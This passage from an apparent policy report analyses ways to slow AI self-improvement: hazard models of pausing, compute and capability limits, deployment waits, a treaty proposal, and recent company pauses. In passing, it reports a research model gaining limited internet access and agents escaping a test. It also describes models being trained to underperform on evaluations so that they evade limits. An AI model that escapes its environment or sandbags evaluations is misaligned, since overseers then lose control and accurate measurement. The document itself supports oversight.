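At the start of the scenario, a month of safety research adds 0.086 to *S*, the hazard ahead is 1.39, and the current model's hazard is 0.002. Pausing for a month at that point reduces the total hazard by about 0.12. From about the sixteenth month, pausing does more harm than good, because the current model is very dangerous and little hazard remains ahead.

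Gan tested whether a company that pauses for a year and moves its research compute to safety should wait for stronger models, which might make safety research more productive. Even if safety research became three times as productive by the end of takeoff, the best time to pause was still the beginning. The best start moved to the ninth month only when half of what researchers had learned from early models also became useless for the final one. Waiting until then lowered the final risk from 30% to 27%, so pausing too early would add little risk in this scenario, while pausing too late could be very dangerous.

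### Limiting both danger and delay

A regulator might want to promise that the danger will stay below a ceiling and that no rival will have time to take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Gan combines that deadline with a ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. If the companies slow down just enough to stay below the ceiling, the delay depends on how much safety research protects against the danger.

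| Productivity of safety research | Delay needed |
|---|---|
| As assumed in the scenario | 12 months |
| Half as much | 25 months |
| A quarter as much | 52 months |

Only the 12-month delay meets the deadline. A company can do better by devoting all its compute to safety for the first year. By then it has four times the compute, so it can follow its original research plan with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. With this plan, the company can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months. Below 57%, the company can't keep both promises under any plan.

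Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe, so a regulator can't tell which of these cases applies. Gan's model also leaves out the rival's decisions and assumes that companies obey the rules. The model is most useful for showing why the effect of safety research needs to be measured. Evidence that the research works well would make a strict limit practical, but if it turned out to work poorly, regulators would have to accept more danger or a longer delay.

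A monthly ceiling also gives less protection than it seems to, because the risk accumulates. If all three companies stayed exactly at the limit for 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would reach 77%. A limit on total risk over the whole takeoff would avoid this problem.

### Rules for companies that stay separate

Many employees of AI companies want the means to slow down, even if they don't all want to use them yet. In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

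John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help make it common knowledge that coordination may be needed. That could matter even before any rule exists, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether two companies race or hold back can depend on what each expects the other to do.

Chan and colleagues made more detailed proposals in September. The writers included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. They suggested that companies report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and automated researchers, so that governments could detect an intelligence explosion early. Companies would also report incidents and explain how they decide to use a model more widely in their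 own work.

The same paper suggests limiting how much capability can rise in a given period. Such a limit applies directly to what people want to control, but it depends on measuring capability. Suppose a rule allowed a rise of ten points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores are uncertain by several points, and a company could delay testing a model or train it to do badly on the tests.

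The AI Futures Project's *How to Pace the US Frontier* (2026) offers four other rules. Gan lists what inspectors would have to check for each.

| Rule | Example | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | That nobody trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | What the company uses its compute for |
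| Delay before using models in research | Nine months | Which models the researchers use |
| Limit on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

The minimum shares would leave 5% of compute for making AI more capable. In Gan's model, research speed depends on the square root of compute, so a company that previously used 50% for this research would do it about a third as fast.

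A delay before using new models in research seems easier to check, because a company's records show which models its researchers use. But it slows progress most when AI is improving fastest. In Gan's scenario, that is near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, a 21-month delay would raise the probability of catastrophe by 17 percentage points.

All these rules need someone who can see inside the companies. Amodei wants every leading company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as some banks do for their supervisors. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators could examine both the finished models and how a company trains them, and could notice if researchers ignored a rule.

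### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In the November essay, Amodei also proposed a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, the details of which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If a new model were significantly more capable than earlier ones, its developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

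Over five generations of models, the waits add up to 300 to 450 days, or 10 to 15 months. In an invented example, five generations would take 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 months without the waits, and work on the next model stops during each wait.

| Wait for each model | Time for five generations | Length of the last generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | 1 month |
| 14 days | 18 months | 1.5 months |
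| 60 days | 26 months | 3 months |
| 90 days | 31 months | 4 months |

The wait has the largest relative effect when generations are short. It also sets a minimum generation time. By Ord's theorem, this minimum rules out infinite growth by a fixed date, though growth could still be very fast.

The delay would probably be shorter than 10 to 15 months, because the company could keep using its previous model for research. If a new model makes research twice as fast, the old one does in 60 days what the new one would do in 30, so each 60-day wait delays research by 30 days. Five waits then delay it by five months rather than ten. If the new model makes research only 25% faster, each wait delays it by 12 days. The rule therefore slows large advances much more than small ones, which is useful if the aim is to prevent an explosion.

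A company might try to avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps. Ten improvements of 10% each multiply capability by about 2.6, even if no model's capability counts as significantly greater than that of the one before. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

*Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a different proposal from OpenAI's leaders, that the world should limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people and raise the limit as safety methods improve. Reece observes that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, and OpenAI's leaders with how far it gets ahead of people. The two limits could work together, since a wait gives researchers time to study a model and a cap sets where they should stop if they still don't understand it.

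### A treaty to postpone superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1. The threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty is a thousand times higher. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing AI.

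A limit on compute would become weaker every year if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations five years from now could achieve what today takes more than 240 times as many. They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it is necessary here.

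To enforce the treaty, members would move any group of more than 16 H100-class chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Governments would look for hidden chips by tracking sales and electricity use. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

The plan was easier to carry out before AI did much AI research. A company that already has a model that can find better algorithms can keep using it to search for them after new training runs stop. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt progress before this point, because inspectors would otherwise also have to control how companies run existing models. A treaty signed today would need these more intrusive controls, as would MacAskill's project, for the same reason.

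The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). Chan and colleagues cite it for its work on verifying international agreements and on how countries might deter one another from expanding automated research. They want governments to develop such methods in advance, because an intelligence explosion could move faster than ordinary policymaking.

Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. Scher and colleagues think alignment is probably so hard that even five years might not be enough to solve it. If a year or two of careful work would solve the main problems, a halt lasting decades would sacrifice a great deal for little extra safety, but if those problems need more time than that, a short pause would only postpone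 the catastrophe.

### What happened when companies acted alone

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of Amodei's wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic moved more staff to security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The extra time produced useful work, but the number of fixes does not measure how much the risk of catastrophe fell.

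Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He argues that even a 14-day wait prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one. Häggström finds a 14-day wait hopelessly short. If six more generations lead to an AI that nobody can stop, six such waits add only 84 days, and less if anyone makes progress during them.

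OpenAI paused some of its work in response to more immediate problems. In August 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

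These pauses show that a leading company can stop its most important work without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But they lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI could resume once it had dealt with a specific danger, so they are weak evidence that any company would stop for a year because of a fault that nobody had yet found.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. A pause like this can protect the public, but it doesn't slow the feedback loop if the company's own researchers keep using the models. It could leave outsiders knowing less about how capable AI has become.

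Häggström thinks companies should stop even if nobody else does, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. But if the nearest rival is two months behind and keeps going, stopping delays the same level of AI by only about two months. Stopping is then worthwhile mainly if it persuades other companies or governments to act. A company that stops may get much more attention than one that only warns, but it will have less influence over how its rivals build the next models.

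### Cheating and countries outside the agreement

A company or country might pretend to comply while continuing in secret. Inspectors can stop this from succeeding without finding every chip, because a small project progresses more slowly. In the growth equation with λ at 0.6, a hidden project with a tenth of the usual compute progresses about a quarter as fast as normal. It keeps falling behind if everyone else slows to half speed, but gains on them if they stop completely. A complete halt therefore needs much better inspection than a moderate slowdown.

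This margin depends on λ. If λ is 0.3, the hidden project progresses at half speed and keeps pace with the others. A project that found an unusually efficient algorithm could progress even faster, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips.

They expect most countries to join if the United States and China do. Members could offer security guarantees and access to AI, and use export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse. If a country kept working towards superintelligence anyway, members could take stronger measures to disrupt its work. Such threats could lead to war, so it would be much safer to agree before a crisis on what counts as a violation.

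American companies can slow down before there is a global treaty, but the slowdown can't last indefinitely without one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at four to eight months. The United States could use some of that lead to slow down under a national rule while governments negotiate, and limits on chip exports could help the lead last longer.

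### Competition law and self-interest

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, and consumers have already sued several companies over an alleged agreement of this kind. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A law that set the same delay for every leading company would remove the need for a private agreement.

A law could still favour the companies that helped write it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. He argues the heads of AI companies should not have so much power over the rules. Costly assessments could also keep smaller competitors out of the market.

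Parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. The wait would apply only to significantly more capable models, so it would mostly burden the leading companies. His motives matter less than who sets the rules. An independent agency could decide the length of the wait, and the strictest requirements could apply only to companies with the most capable research systems.

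The government might abuse its powers too. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written law could let it slow every company except a favourite. Public criteria and a right of appeal would make this harder, although an appeal that takes a year would help little during an 18-month takeoff.

### Sharing safety research

Companies that want to slow down together can still share discoveries, but the effect depends on which ones they share. In Gan's equation, sharing safety research raises *S*, the knowledge that protects each company's models, while sharing capability research raises *v*, the speed at which the followers improve their models. Sharing capability research can reduce the leader's advantage and everyone's reason to hurry, but it also gives careless groups more powerful AI.

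Some findings, such as a report of how agents escaped from a test or a method for detecting deception, mainly help other companies avoid the same problem. Others, such as a way to train a model with half the compute, mainly help them build stronger models. Many findings do both. For example, training models with human feedback makes them better at following their developers' intentions and also more useful.

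Because of this overlap, a company could satisfy rules that reserve compute for safety by labeling ordinary product research as safety work. The AI Futures Project's proposal counts only published safety research, so outsiders can judge it. Some results would be dangerous to publish in full, such as the exact weaknesses of a monitoring system. Companies could give those results only to evaluators and affected developers.

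Sharing safety research also works better when companies cannot respond by speeding up. In Gan's racing model, companies went faster when safety research became more productive, which cancelled part of the benefit. A common speed limit could prevent that loss.
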